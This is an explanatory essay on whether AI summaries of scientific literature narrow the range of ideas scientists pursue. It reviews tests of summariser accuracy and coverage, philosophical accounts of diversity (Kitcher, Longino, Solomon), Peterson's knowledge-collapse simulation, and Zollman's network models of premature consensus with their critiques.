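# Do Language Model Summaries Erode the Epistemic Diversity That Scientific Communities Need?

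## Why summaries might matter to scientific communities

Epistemic diversity is variety in the beliefs and methods of a community's members and in the ideas they pursue. Philosophers of science have long argued that research needs some of it, because if everyone in a field backs the same idea, nobody is left to find out that it is wrong. In the past few years, scientists have started using programs built on language models to get short summaries of what their field believes. Some philosophers and social scientists fear that these summaries give the most common view more weight than it deserves, and that scientists who rely on them will drop rival ideas too soon.

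### How a language model summarises

A language model is a computer program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. Its developers adjust its parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, until it is good at predicting the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) in a passage. To write, the model predicts a next word, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Further training makes it likely to follow a question with a useful answer. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work this way.

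A language model summarizes a paper by writing new sentences, and each word depends on both the paper's text and patterns from the model's training. No rule determines which findings the summary includes or how firmly it states them. Models can make small errors even when asked to copy text. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked three tools to pull a supporting quotation from each of 102 weather papers. Google's NotebookLM, which answers from documents its user uploads, altered the wording in 7 of its 101 quotations. The coding agents Codex and Claude Code altered none.

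Most tools for questions about a whole literature use retrieval, in which software searches the web or a database for relevant documents and adds their text to the model's input before the model writes anything. AI search engines work this way, and so does Consensus, a commercial tool for academics. According to the McGill Office for Science and Society's *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?*, its free mode summarises up to 10 papers from their abstracts alone, and its most thorough mode covers up to 50. For some questions it also shows a coloured bar with the shares of papers classed as "yes", "possibly", "mixed" or "no". The bar apparently gives a weak study the same weight as a strong one. When the Office asked in 2025 whether ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, can treat cancer, the bar leaned towards yes, although the accompanying text included the caveat that there was too little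 evidence in humans.

*AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes the common design of deep research tools as a loop in which the tool plans smaller questions, retrieves and processes sources, and updates its notes, repeating these steps until it has enough for a report. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) writes the last step as $r = f_\theta(q, D)$, where $r$ is the report, $q$ the question, $D$ the pool of documents the tool has gathered, and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The formula shows that a report can go wrong because the pool leaves out part of the field or because the model misjudges the balance of what is in the pool.

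The pool of papers that AI tools draw on can have large gaps. Al Kalbani and colleagues started from a published review that had found 102 articles using the term "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. In the summer of 2026, they had five AI tools search for the same articles. The best tool found 42, and all five together found 57. Together they found 78% of the articles from 2020 onwards but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. Many of the misses were due to lack of access. When the researchers logged in through a university library, Codex found 82 articles instead of 42, and Claude Code found 79 instead of 15. So two scientists with equally good models can receive summaries of rather different literatures, depending on what their universities pay for.

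From here on, "summariser" means any system built on a language model that condenses one or more sources into a short answer, from a chatbot given one pasted paper to a deep research tool.

### Systematic reviews and scientific consensus

Scientists were condensing literatures long before they had summarisers, and medicine has a strict procedure for it called the systematic review. Experts synthesise all the studies on a question, using a method fixed in advance. Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues (2024) describe this process in *Chapter I* of the handbook of Cochrane, an international network that produces such reviews. The reviewers first write a protocol that sets out which kinds of study will count, and only then collect and assess the evidence. The order matters because, according to other Cochrane guidance, the main problem with ad hoc searching and selection is bias. Reviewers who choose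 studies as they go along can easily end up with the ones that suit them, even when acting in good faith.

A full review often takes more than two years from the publication of its protocol, whereas the slower academic summarisers in the McGill test needed about ten minutes. Jung, a computer scientist at Princeton, reports in *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* on a test of whether AI tools can replace such reviews. Jung and two colleagues compared the tools' conclusions with the experts' on about 9,100 questions that Cochrane reviews had answered. They blocked the tools from accessing the reviews and scored each conclusion from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines correctness with coverage. The best tool, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.337. The team also tested public products without blocking access to the reviews. More than half of the conclusions from Google's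 AI Overview, the summary that appears above its search results, contained at least one claim that contradicted the Cochrane review.

A systematic review can inform a scientific consensus but does not create one. Scientific consensus is broad agreement among a field's specialists on the answer to a question. It forms without a vote, as laboratories repeat each other's results, critics run out of objections, and researchers begin to present an answer as settled in reviews and textbooks. Less reassuringly, it also forms when supporters of the losing view retire or move to other topics and no one replaces them, and from outside the two processes can look much the same.

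A consensus is also not always uniform or permanent. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) examines the literature on high-temperature superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance at higher temperatures than older theory predicted. Early on, most physicists explained them by the mechanism that works for ordinary superconductors, in which vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs. New materials and techniques then broke that agreement up into several competing hypotheses, and support for each one varies from one family of materials to another. Even the researchers who did the study found it hard to agree fully on how to read the evidence. A one-paragraph answer to "what causes high-temperature superconductivity?" therefore has to leave out a good deal, most of it disagreement.

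### The worry as an argument

The best-known statement of the worry is by the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) describe scientists' hope for an AI "Oracle" that can summarise a literature too large for any person to read. They compare the likely result to a farm that grows a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to pests. Scientists who rely on the same tools may come to favour the questions and viewpoints that suit those tools, while still believing that they are exploring everything. Their concern covers every use of AI in research, including simulated participants and automated peer review, so the argument about summaries is narrower and easier to test.

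Suppose a physicist who works on high-temperature superconductors has one doctoral student to assign. She suspects that crystal vibrations matter more than most of her colleagues think, and she has sketched an experiment to find out. Before deciding, she asks a deep research tool what binds the electrons in these materials. Suppose also that six in ten recent papers favour magnetic fluctuations and the rest divide among several rivals. The report she receives has two pages on magnetic fluctuations and, near the end, one sentence on "other proposals". She concludes that the field has moved on and gives the student a project on magnetism. Her decision is sensible given what she read, but the report made a six-to-four split look closer to nine to one. If thirty other groups ask the same tool the same question, it may be a long time before anyone runs the vibration experiment.

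Spelled out, the worry has four premises.

1. On hard problems, a community does better if rival ideas stay in play for a time. Evidence that communities which agree quickly on hard problems are right just as often would count against this.
2. Language model summaries give the majority view more than its share. This is false if summaries, checked against their sources, give each view roughly the share it has there, or give minority views more.
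3. Many scientists act on summaries from the same few systems. The premise fails if scientists mostly check the sources before deciding what to work on, or if they draw on many systems whose answers differ.
4. Scientists therefore drop rival ideas sooner, and false convergence, meaning agreement on a worse theory or method that leaves the better one untested, becomes more common. It would count against this if fields that rely heavily on summarisers kept their rival ideas alive as long as similar fields that do not, and agreed on mistakes no more often.

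The worry holds only if all four are true. If early agreement does no harm, a summariser that speeds it up saves resources. If scientists use summaries to find papers and then read those papers, a lopsided summary does them little harm.

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the premise about rival ideas to two philosophers. Helen Longino argued in 1990 that a community whose members hold one another to account can correct biases that no member could remove alone. Kevin Zollman argued in 2010 that communities which converge too quickly can settle on an inferior theory, and that a temporary spread of positions improves the result in the long run. The premise follows Zollman in saying "for a time", because a field that never agreed on anything could never use what it had learned.

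Small tests have found opposite faults in how summaries balance competing views. Al Kalbani and colleagues also had three tools write a synthesis of the Spanish plume papers, with instructions not to call anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it. Asked where the literature agreed, all three answered with more confidence than the papers supported, and one wrote of "absolute consensus". Overstating agreement is close to, though not quite the same as, giving a majority too large a share, which is the fault the premise describes. In the McGill test, by contrast, ChatGPT created a false balance by treating homeopathy for colds as a question with two respectable sides.

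Issues in Science and Technology (2026) cites a survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools in 2025, up from 37% a year before. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists for *AI in Science*, and nearly half used AI every day. Use also seems to be concentrated on a few products. The Decoder's *Scientists see potential in AI but hesitate to embrace it, survey finds* describes an older poll by the publisher Wiley in which 81% of the researchers who used AI used ChatGPT.

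Scientists can use a language model without acting on its summaries. The closest evidence on whether they act on them comes from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* page adds that 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas, though three messages on the subject were enough to count, as the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 notes in *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026). The same article breaks down the messages about ideas. In about 36% the scientist wanted to refine an existing idea, in 35% they wanted help with a specific problem, and in 23% they wanted a research question to pursue, which is closest to what the physicist in the example did. Liao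 and colleagues also found that scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after only about a third of their requests, although they may have checked other answers outside the chat. Everyone in the sample had signed up for a ChatGPT plan, so the results probably overstate how much scientists in general rely on it.

It is hardest to observe whether any of this makes scientists drop rival ideas sooner. In 许 (2026), *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, a news report on the OpenAI study, the research-integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik warns that scientists who get their ideas from AI may crowd onto the same popular topics. The scientists whom Codreanu and colleagues surveyed reported a tilt towards safer questions, but also more insights from across fields, which ought to widen the range of ideas they consider. Both findings are self-reported. Some philosophers have tried to get round this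 difficulty with computer simulations, in which they can give a whole community the same adviser. In one simulation, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, found that uniform advice pushed scientists into agreeing too early except under rather special conditions, while advice fitted to each scientist's project often helped the community.

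## What epistemic diversity means

Epistemic diversity is mainly variety in what scientists believe and what they pursue. Among physicists who study high-temperature superconductors, variety in belief is the spread of their credences, or degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Variety in pursuit is the range of ideas they work on and methods they use. Two other kinds of variety matter to science largely because they affect belief and pursuit. One is variety in reading, which is the range of explanations that reach the physicists through papers, reviews and summaries, and the space each one gets. The other is variety in people, which covers differences in training, experience and social background.

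Authors use the term "epistemic diversity" in different ways. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* applies it to the range of valid answers, explanations and lines of reasoning that a model offers its users. By that standard, a model that is always right can still narrow its users' view if it always gives the same explanation when several would be valid. Rolin (2019), in *The Epistemic Significance of Diversity*, separates cognitive diversity, such as differences in research style, skills or evidence, from social diversity, such as differences in values, gender or nationality.

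### How the kinds come apart

Suppose every superconductivity researcher were 70% confident that magnetic fluctuations bind the electrons. The field would have no diversity of belief on this question, yet a third of its laboratories might still work on other explanations, because someone ought to check them or because a surprising result would greatly advance a researcher's career.

Researchers can also hold different beliefs but use the same method. Messeri and Crockett point out that when online studies became popular in social science, questionnaires in which people describe themselves became more common than measurements of what people do, because they are easy to run online. Two psychologists could read opposing reviews about willpower, form opposite beliefs, and both send out an online questionnaire. If people describe their own willpower inaccurately, neither psychologist will find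 out.

Variety in people does not guarantee the other kinds of variety either. A laboratory can recruit from twelve countries and train everyone in one technique. So a study showing that language models give similar answers is evidence about variety in what scientists read, and a count of the topics they publish on is evidence about variety in what they pursue, but neither can replace the other.

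### Kitcher on dividing the work

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) asks whether a community of perfectly reasonable scientists might do worse than a less reasonable one. He begins with phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning materials gave off. Suppose that one morning in 1787 the evidence favoured phlogiston over Lavoisier's new chemistry by 0.51 to 0.49, and that an experiment at noon reversed the figures. If every chemist backs the better-supported theory, nobody works on Lavoisier's theory before noon, and soon afterwards nobody works on phlogiston. Kitcher thinks that when the evidence is this close, the community would do better if some chemists were slow to change their minds.

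One reply is that everyone can believe the better theory while some people work on the other. Kitcher accepts this distinction between believing a theory and working on it, but thinks it leaves a puzzle. Someone who wants true beliefs for herself has every reason to work on the theory she thinks true. Working on the weaker one makes sense only if she belongs to a group whose other members are working on the stronger one.

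Kitcher then works out how a group should split. Chemists want the structure of an important molecule, and they can use X-ray crystallography or guess by building physical models. Everyone agrees that crystallography is the better bet. Let the chance that method $i$ succeeds with $n$ people on it be

$$P_i(n) = p_i\,(1 - e^{-kn}),$$

where $p_i$ is its chance with unlimited staff and $k$ is how quickly extra people help. Kitcher assumes that at most one method will work. With $N$ chemists in all, the number who should use crystallography is

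$$n = \frac{kN + \ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k}.$$

For illustration, suppose there are 100 chemists, $k = 0.05$, and the prospects are 0.6 for crystallography and 0.3 for model-building. If everyone chooses crystallography, the community has about a 60% chance of finding the structure. If 57 choose it and 43 build models, the chance is about 83%. It is sensible for each chemist to pick the better method, but when they all do, the community's chance of success is about 23 percentage points lower than with the split.

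Kitcher's solution relies on scientists' ambition. Suppose there is a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. A crowded method then becomes less attractive, and chemists start to leave it. With the same figures, they stop moving when 72 use crystallography and 28 build models, which gives the community about an 81% chance of success, nearly as good as the best split. But if a method needs a critical mass of people to make progress, a scientist who switches to it alone achieves nothing, and a large community can get stuck with everyone on the same method. Kitcher suggests that laboratory heads help because they can move a whole group at once. The mechanism also depends on scientists knowing roughly how promising and how crowded each method is, and they might well get that information from a summary.

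### Longino and Solomon on criticism and dissent

Helen Longino values variety for the criticism it produces. In Longino's account, data support a theory only with the help of background assumptions, and people who all share an assumption are unlikely to notice it. Rolin gives the example of a 1970s dispute over human evolution, between a story centred on men hunting and one centred on women gathering. The evidence was not enough to decide between them, and each relied on the assumption that one sex's behaviour had driven the evolution of the whole species.

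Variety in people helps because people with different values are more likely to spot each other's assumptions, but only if the community listens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) lists Longino's four conditions for a community: places for criticism, beliefs that change in response to it, public standards for judging it, and a rough equality of intellectual authority, which members can lose by refusing to answer their critics. Two laboratories that pursue rival theories and never read each other's papers would satisfy Kitcher but would not meet Longino's conditions.

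The philosopher Miriam Solomon asks less of individual scientists. She thinks a community should keep any theory that explains some data its rivals cannot, even if its defenders are biased or stubborn, because their stubbornness stops the community from ignoring those data. For example, in the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that no force could move continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the idea of continental drift, which turned out to be right.

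Solomon also studied the consensus conferences of the US National Institutes of Health and found that they tended to come after researchers had agreed, and mainly passed the agreement on to doctors, insurers and the public. A summariser, by contrast, will produce what looks like a consensus statement whenever anyone asks for one, even during a dispute. It is hard to say how much dissent a field needs. In *Norms of epistemic diversity*, Solomon (2006) calls diversity "a blunt epistemic tool", meaning that there are usually several adequate ways to spread a field's efforts and no single correct one.

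### Monocultures and the illusion of exploratory breadth

Messeri and Crockett use their comparison with single-crop farming to describe two losses. A monoculture of knowing arises when scientists favor one way of asking questions, and of deciding when an answer is good enough, over the others. Messeri and Crockett expect AI tools to favor quantitative and predictive approaches, so that questions about context and meaning get less attention. This is mostly a loss of variety in pursuit. A monoculture of knowers arises when science reflects a single standpoint, for example because a tool that carries the assumptions of its developers and training data takes over work that many kinds of people used to do.

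Messeri and Crockett use the term "illusion of exploratory breadth" for scientists' mistaken belief that they are still exploring everything. The illusion accompanies a monoculture of knowing, because many new results can hide how narrow the search has become. Readers of summaries could make a similar mistake. If a report on superconductors mentions three rival explanations, a newcomer may assume there are no others.

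This can happen even when scientists don't defer to a tool. Fazelpour and colleagues note that a tool's design determines things such as which sources it consults and how it ranks results, and that users can adopt these choices without knowing anyone made them. Messeri and Crockett argue that variety could be lost but do not measure a loss. Their evidence for the value of variety comes mostly from studies of teams, such as findings that papers by more demographically diverse teams receive more citations.

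### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

Knowledge collapse is a lasting shrinkage of the range of ideas in circulation, caused by reliance on a narrow source. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, adds that people come to think the missing ideas were not worth having, and so stop looking for them. One of Peterson's examples is the choice between reading a whole book and reading a two-paragraph summary by a language model.

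Peterson's simulation represents the truth about a subject as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas near the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people decide whether to learn in the traditional way, use a cheaper AI tool or do nothing. A traditional learner draws a point at random from the whole curve. An AI user draws from a version with the tails cut off, in the standard set-up at 0.75 standard deviations from the middle. Public knowledge is a curve smoothed from the 100 most recent draws. People earn more the further their draw moves the public curve towards the true one, and they use past earnings to judge which way of learning earns more.

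AI users keep adding points near the middle of the public curve, so its tails get thinner. Rare ideas then become more valuable, which gives people who notice a reason to pay for traditional learning again. Whether they notice in time depends on how fast they learn from past earnings and how cheap the AI is. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives that treats the public curve as all there is to know and searches only within its width.

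Peterson measures the gap between the two curves on a scale from 0, for identical curves, to 1, for curves that do not overlap. After nine generations, the gap was 0.09 when AI cost the same as traditional learning, 0.22 when it cost 20% less and 0.40 when it cost half as much. The AI did little harm when it left out only ideas more than two standard deviations from the middle. Without new generations, the tails thinned but the loss did not keep growing, so the collapse depends on newcomers who mistake what they have inherited for the whole subject.

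In the model, every idea in the tails is part of the truth, so losing one is always harmful. In a real field many rare ideas are wrong, which limits what the model can tell us about science. The simulation also assumes that the AI is narrow, and only tests on real summaries can show how much they leave out.

Economists also use "knowledge collapse" for a different process. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model people who stop making the effort to learn because AI gives them advice tailored to their situation. That effort used to add to what everyone knew, so shared knowledge shrinks even if the advice is good. According to *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), this result depends on how strongly people's effort responds to AI, which Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar did not measure.

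Model collapse is a different problem, in which language models get worse by learning from their own output. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed body of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model and retrained each group on its pooled output for ten rounds. The single model did best at first, but the group of four did best over all ten rounds. These models are far smaller than commercial ones, but the result gives a reason to care how many different systems scientists use.

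### What a summary can narrow by itself

A summary can directly reduce the variety of what people read. If it leaves out the crystal-vibration explanation, a physicist who reads nothing else will not come across it. Whether this is a loss depends on what she would have read otherwise, since three papers by close colleagues might have covered even fewer rival explanations. The narrowing can also spread through people who write their own text. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes the article without its help. No AI detector would flag the article, but its substance still comes from the model. Writers who all rely on Google's top results produce a similar narrowing, though AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

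A summary changes beliefs only if readers accept it, and a specialist with her own data may not. Its effect on pursuit is less direct, and a summary that favours the majority could even increase variety. Suppose a summary gives the split among the 100 chemists, 72 of whom use crystallography, as 90 to 10. A crystallographer who believes this, and who still thinks as well of model-building as before, will calculate that switching to it raises her chance of the prize from about 0.7% to about 1.2%, so she should switch. But if she takes the small number of model-builders as a sign that the method doesn't work, she will stay where she is. The effect on pursuit therefore depends on whether scientists treat a method's popularity as competition or as evidence that it works.

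Summaries could change who works in a field only slowly, if at all, by affecting whose work gets noticed. Messeri and Crockett cite studies in which scholars from minority groups made more innovative contributions than others, but fellow scientists used those contributions less. Summaries that favor highly cited work could make that worse. Summaries could have a quicker effect if people with different backgrounds all start from the same account of the field, because they may then have less to disagree about.

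### Is diversity worth anything in itself?

A sceptic can object that diversity has no value of its own. A chemistry department with a few phlogiston theorists would be more diverse than today's departments, but no better. People who work on bad ideas take up time and money that others could use well, so a loss of diversity might be progress.

Kevin Zollman largely accepts this. Rolin explains that Zollman values only temporary variety, called transient diversity, and only because it leads to better agreement in the end. His argument rests on a bandit model, a simulation in which scientists repeatedly choose between options of uncertain success and learn from the results.

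Kitcher's work includes a rule for when the variety should end. Suppose that one of two theories is true, with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$. If everyone works on the likelier theory, the community gains $u_1$ if it is true and loses $u_1$ if it is false, so it can expect $(q_1 - q_2)u_1$. If it divides its scientists so that both theories get a fair chance, the true theory overcomes its problems with probability $p$, and settling the dispute in this way is worth $u_2$, which is less than $u_1$. Splitting is better as long as

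$$p\,u_2 > (q_1 - q_2)\,u_1.$$

If $p$ is 0.5 and $u_2$ is four-fifths of $u_1$, the community should stay divided until the favourite's probability reaches 0.7, and then everyone should join it. This result assumes, among other things, that only a true theory can overcome all its problems, an assumption Kitcher calls very optimistic.

Some philosophers want to keep variety for longer. Longino, with Stephen Kellert and C. Kenneth Waters, holds that some phenomena may always need several models that contradict one another, and Solomon thinks that a healthy field always contains dissent. On both views, a field can lose something by reaching even a well-founded consensus. The worry about summaries depends only on Zollman's weaker claim. By that standard, a summary that persuaded chemists to forget phlogiston would have done harm in 1787, when Kitcher's imagined evidence was almost even, but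 would have saved them time in 1804.

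## How a scientific community can settle too early

The worry first assumes that a community does better on hard problems if it keeps pursuing rival ideas for a time. Nobody can rerun the history of a science with more or less disagreement, so most of the evidence comes from simulations of scientists who learn from one another's results. The best known is a bandit model, which the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published in 1998 and Zollman later applied to science. It is named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. A gambler with two machines can find out how often each one pays only by playing it, and each coin spent on the less promising machine can't be spent on the other.

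### The bandit model

Suppose doctors treat a disease with an old drug that works half the time. A new drug comes out, and they know it is either slightly better or slightly worse. It succeeds with probability $0.5 + \varepsilon$ if it is better and $0.5 - \varepsilon$ if it is worse, for some small $\varepsilon$. Each doctor starts with a credence $c$ that the new drug is better. The model then repeats the same round many times.

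1. Each doctor whose credence is above 0.5 uses the new drug, and the others use the old one.
2. Each doctor treats $n$ patients and counts the successes.
3. Each doctor sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with.
4. Each doctor updates her credence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

If a doctor has seen $s$ successes and $f$ failures with the new drug in that round, her new credence $c'$ satisfies

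$$\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \frac{c}{1-c}\left(\frac{0.5+\varepsilon}{0.5-\varepsilon}\right)^{s-f}.$$

The left side is her new odds that the drug is better. The formula depends only on the number of successes minus the number of failures, so equal numbers of each leave her odds unchanged.

Prescribing the old drug gives doctors no new information, because they already know that it works half the time. So if every doctor's credence that the new drug is better falls below 0.5, nobody prescribes it, no new results come in, and the credences never change. If the new drug is in fact better, the community has reached a false convergence. Doctors who wrongly favour the new drug eventually correct their mistake, because they keep prescribing it and collecting evidence against it. In Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, a community always ends up with the old method when the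 old method is better.

The doctors are short-sighted and never try the less promising drug just to learn about it. Zollman has defended this assumption by arguing that careers reward present success, and that each scientist would rather leave the unpromising trial to a colleague and read the results. The doctors also learn only from data, and don't treat a colleague's choice of drug as evidence about what she has seen.

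### A run of bad luck

Suppose a new method succeeds 60% of the time if it is the better one and 40% if it is the worse one. Three scientists, Asha, Ben and Carla, have credences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 that it is better, and it is. Each runs ten trials. Ben and Carla both get five successes and five failures, which leaves everyone's credences unchanged. Asha is unlucky and gets three successes and seven failures. Because she has four more failures than successes, her result multiplies the odds that the method is better by $(0.4/0.6)^4 = 16/81$, or about a fifth.

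If all three share their results, they all apply that factor. Carla's odds in favour fall from 4:1 to 64:81, a credence of 0.44. She was the most confident, so the others give up as well.

| Scientist | Credence at the start | After everyone shares | If Asha's result reaches only Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Ben | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Carla | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

Now suppose Asha and Carla each talk only to Ben. Carla never hears about Asha's bad luck, so she keeps testing. If her next ten trials give a typical six successes, Ben's credence rises to 0.51 and he starts testing again. Two more typical rounds from Ben bring Asha's credence back to 0.6. After four rounds, all three favour the better method, though for most of that time two of them knew less than they could have.

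When all three scientists in the example share their results, each responds correctly to all the evidence there is, and they still abandon a better method forever. This doesn't take extraordinary luck. With these credences, they will give up after the first round if they get 13 or fewer successes in their 30 trials, which happens about 5% of the time with a method that succeeds 60% of the time.

Zollman's example has four medical researchers with credences of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 that a new treatment is better. Only the last two test it. Each of their experiments has a 40% chance of pointing mildly the wrong way, so there is a 16% chance that both do. When that happens and everyone shares results, the most confident researcher's credence falls to 0.46 and all work on the treatment ends. If she had known only her own result, her credence would have fallen only to about 0.56 and she would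 have run a second experiment.

### Sparse and full networks

Bala and Goyal studied how the pattern of contacts affects what a community learns. They first imagined an endless line of people, each of whom sees only the results of their two immediate neighbours. Under mild assumptions, the line always settles on the better option, because some people along it will have enough good luck to keep testing that option. They then added a small "royal family" whose results everyone can see. This removed the guarantee, because a run of bad luck in the royal family can put everyone off the better option at once.

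Research fields don't much resemble an endless line of scientists, so Zollman simulated communities of between three and about ten. He compared a ring, in which each scientist sees only two neighbours' results, with a wheel, which is a ring plus one person in contact with everyone, and a complete network, in which everyone sees all the results. The new method was always better, but the scientists didn't know that and started with random credences. A run ended when everyone had gone back to the old method or everyone was more than 99.99% sure of the new one. Over 10,000 runs for each set-up, scientists in the ring settled on the better method most often, followed by those in the wheel and then those in the complete network.

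That order shows that the damage comes from how much everyone hears, not from the royal family's special position, because the complete network has no centre and still did worse than the wheel. The size of the gap depends on the numbers chosen. In one replication with ten scientists, 1,000 trials per scientist in each round and a new method that succeeds 50.1% of the time, the ring reached the right answer in 97% of runs and the complete network in 89%.

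Philosophers call this the Zollman effect. To check that it did not depend on three hand-picked network shapes, Zollman simulated every possible network of up to six people. Density, the share of possible contacts that exist, best predicted success, and sparser networks did better. Four of the five most reliable six-person networks had so few links that removing any one link would have split the group in two.

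Zollman also compared the complete six-person network with the most reliable one to see why sparse networks hold out longer. After disappointing results with the new method, about four times as many scientists changed their minds in the complete network. When only one scientist was still testing the new method, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have none in the next round. Its members had all seen the same evidence, and their credences were closer to 0.5, so it took less to make the last one stop testing.

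Sparse networks take longer to settle on an answer because they slow the spread of accurate results as well as misleading ones. The five fastest six-person networks were all complete or nearly so. Zollman concluded that a community has to trade speed against reliability, and that the right balance depends on what is at stake. A field that needs a usable answer this year might sensibly accept a higher risk of a wrong one.

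### Stubborn scientists

In Zollman's 2010 version of the model, scientists are uncertain about both methods. Each scientist starts as though she had already seen some number of successes and failures with each one. These imaginary results determine her first estimate and how much new evidence changes it. One real experiment will change the mind of a scientist who starts with three successes and three failures, but it will barely affect the estimate of one who starts with 3,000 of each.

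With weak starting beliefs, seven scientists in a ring again did better than seven in a complete network. As Zollman made the starting beliefs stronger, the complete network improved and the ring got worse. The two did about equally well when scientists could start with up to about 3,000 imaginary successes and as many failures, and beyond that the complete network was clearly ahead. Scientists with strong starting beliefs don't drop a method after one bad batch of results, so sharing everything does them no harm. In a ring, they saw so few results that many of them still disagreed when Zollman stopped the simulation after 10,000 rounds.

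Limited communication and stubbornness each protect a community from settling too early, but together they do worse than either alone. This is why Zollman values diversity only when it is transient.

### The stomach ulcer case

Zollman's historical example is the peptic ulcer, a sore in the lining of the stomach or upper gut. In the late nineteenth century, some doctors blamed bacteria and others blamed stomach acid. In 1954, the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported on biopsies from more than 1,000 people and found no bacteria living in their stomachs, but his staining method was poorly suited to showing the bacterium linked to ulcers. For the next few decades, doctors mostly treated ulcers by reducing acid, which relieved the symptoms but did not cure the disease. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor who treated patients with antibiotics from 1958, apparently had good results but could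 not get them published and was eventually fined.

In 1979, Robin Warren saw the bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* in a human stomach. Colleagues were slow to believe him and Barry Marshall, so Marshall drank a culture of it, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. The two won the Nobel Prize in 2005. Zollman reads Palmer's study as the unlucky batch of data. Because everyone read it and reasonably believed it, nobody kept testing the bacterial theory. If fewer people had heard about the study, the theory might have been accepted sooner.

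Philosophers have often repeated this story, but it probably didn't happen that way. For *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched a medical database for English-language articles on the causes of peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before Palmer's paper, and analysed the text of 162 of them. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those just listed it among others. The string "acid" appeared in 145. The sample leaves out work in other languages, and the search could have missed some articles because many were labelled by indexing software rather than people. But if the bacterial theory had been a serious rival in 1953, more of the articles on causes would probably have mentioned it.

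Several things had already weakened the bacterial theory of ulcers. Early in the century, researchers had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not repeat their results. One of the first group, Edward Rosenow, thought that the infection started in the teeth and tonsils and recommended surgery to remove its source, which hurt the theory's reputation. Surgeons had also found that they could treat ulcers fairly well by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion. Wartime doctors noticed a surge of ulcers among soldiers and blamed stress, and some tried to define an "ulcer personality". By 1950, many researchers thought that ulcers had several causes at once, so they were not choosing between two explanations.

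Radomski and colleagues also doubt that a widely read error would normally go unchallenged, because the more people read a study, the more of them could find the flaw. Two researchers had already found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients in 1940 and warned about the staining problem, and Palmer cited them. The ulcer case still shows that a field can leave a good idea untested for decades, but it doesn't show that too much communication was to blame. Radomski and colleagues think a case that does will be hard to find. Communities rarely abandon a better theory altogether, and more often they split and a controversy follows. The other famous cases are Mendel's genetics and continental drift, and the trouble doesn't seem to have come from a misleading result that spread too widely in either one.

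### How hard the problem has to be

The objection that has most changed how philosophers read the model is about the success rates it assumes. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) points out that Zollman always made the better method succeed 50.1% of the time and the worse one 50%. The paper reports simulations with other values. With ten scientists and 1,000 trials each per round, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time, and zero at 52.5% and above.

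Suppose five of the ten scientists are testing the new method, so that each round produces 5,000 trials. If the method succeeds 50.1% of the time, failures will outnumber successes in about 44% of rounds, so the pooled evidence is little better than a coin toss. If it succeeds 52.5% of the time, failures will outnumber successes in only about 0.02% of rounds, so keeping the results from some of the scientists protects them from a misleading outcome that almost never occurs.

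The effect also fades as communities grow. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, Rosenstock and colleagues found that scientists in a complete network reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs, and those in a ring did so in every run. But the complete network took 20 rounds on average and the ring took 1,977. Few people would wait about a hundred times as long for an improvement of less than one percentage point. Smaller batches of data make the effect larger, because a scientist who runs ten trials is much more likely to be misled than one who runs 1,000. That is why Asha, Ben and Carla could go wrong so easily even though their new method was plainly better.

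Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sparse communication helps only when learning is difficult, which in Zollman's model means that the rival methods are nearly equal, the community is small or the data come in small batches. They never saw the effect reverse in that model, but they couldn't detect it over most of the range they tested. They also point out that it is odd for scientists to share less data in exactly the situations where data are scarce. Scientists could instead demand more evidence before they drop a theory, or keep testing both theories for longer, and still use everything their colleagues find.

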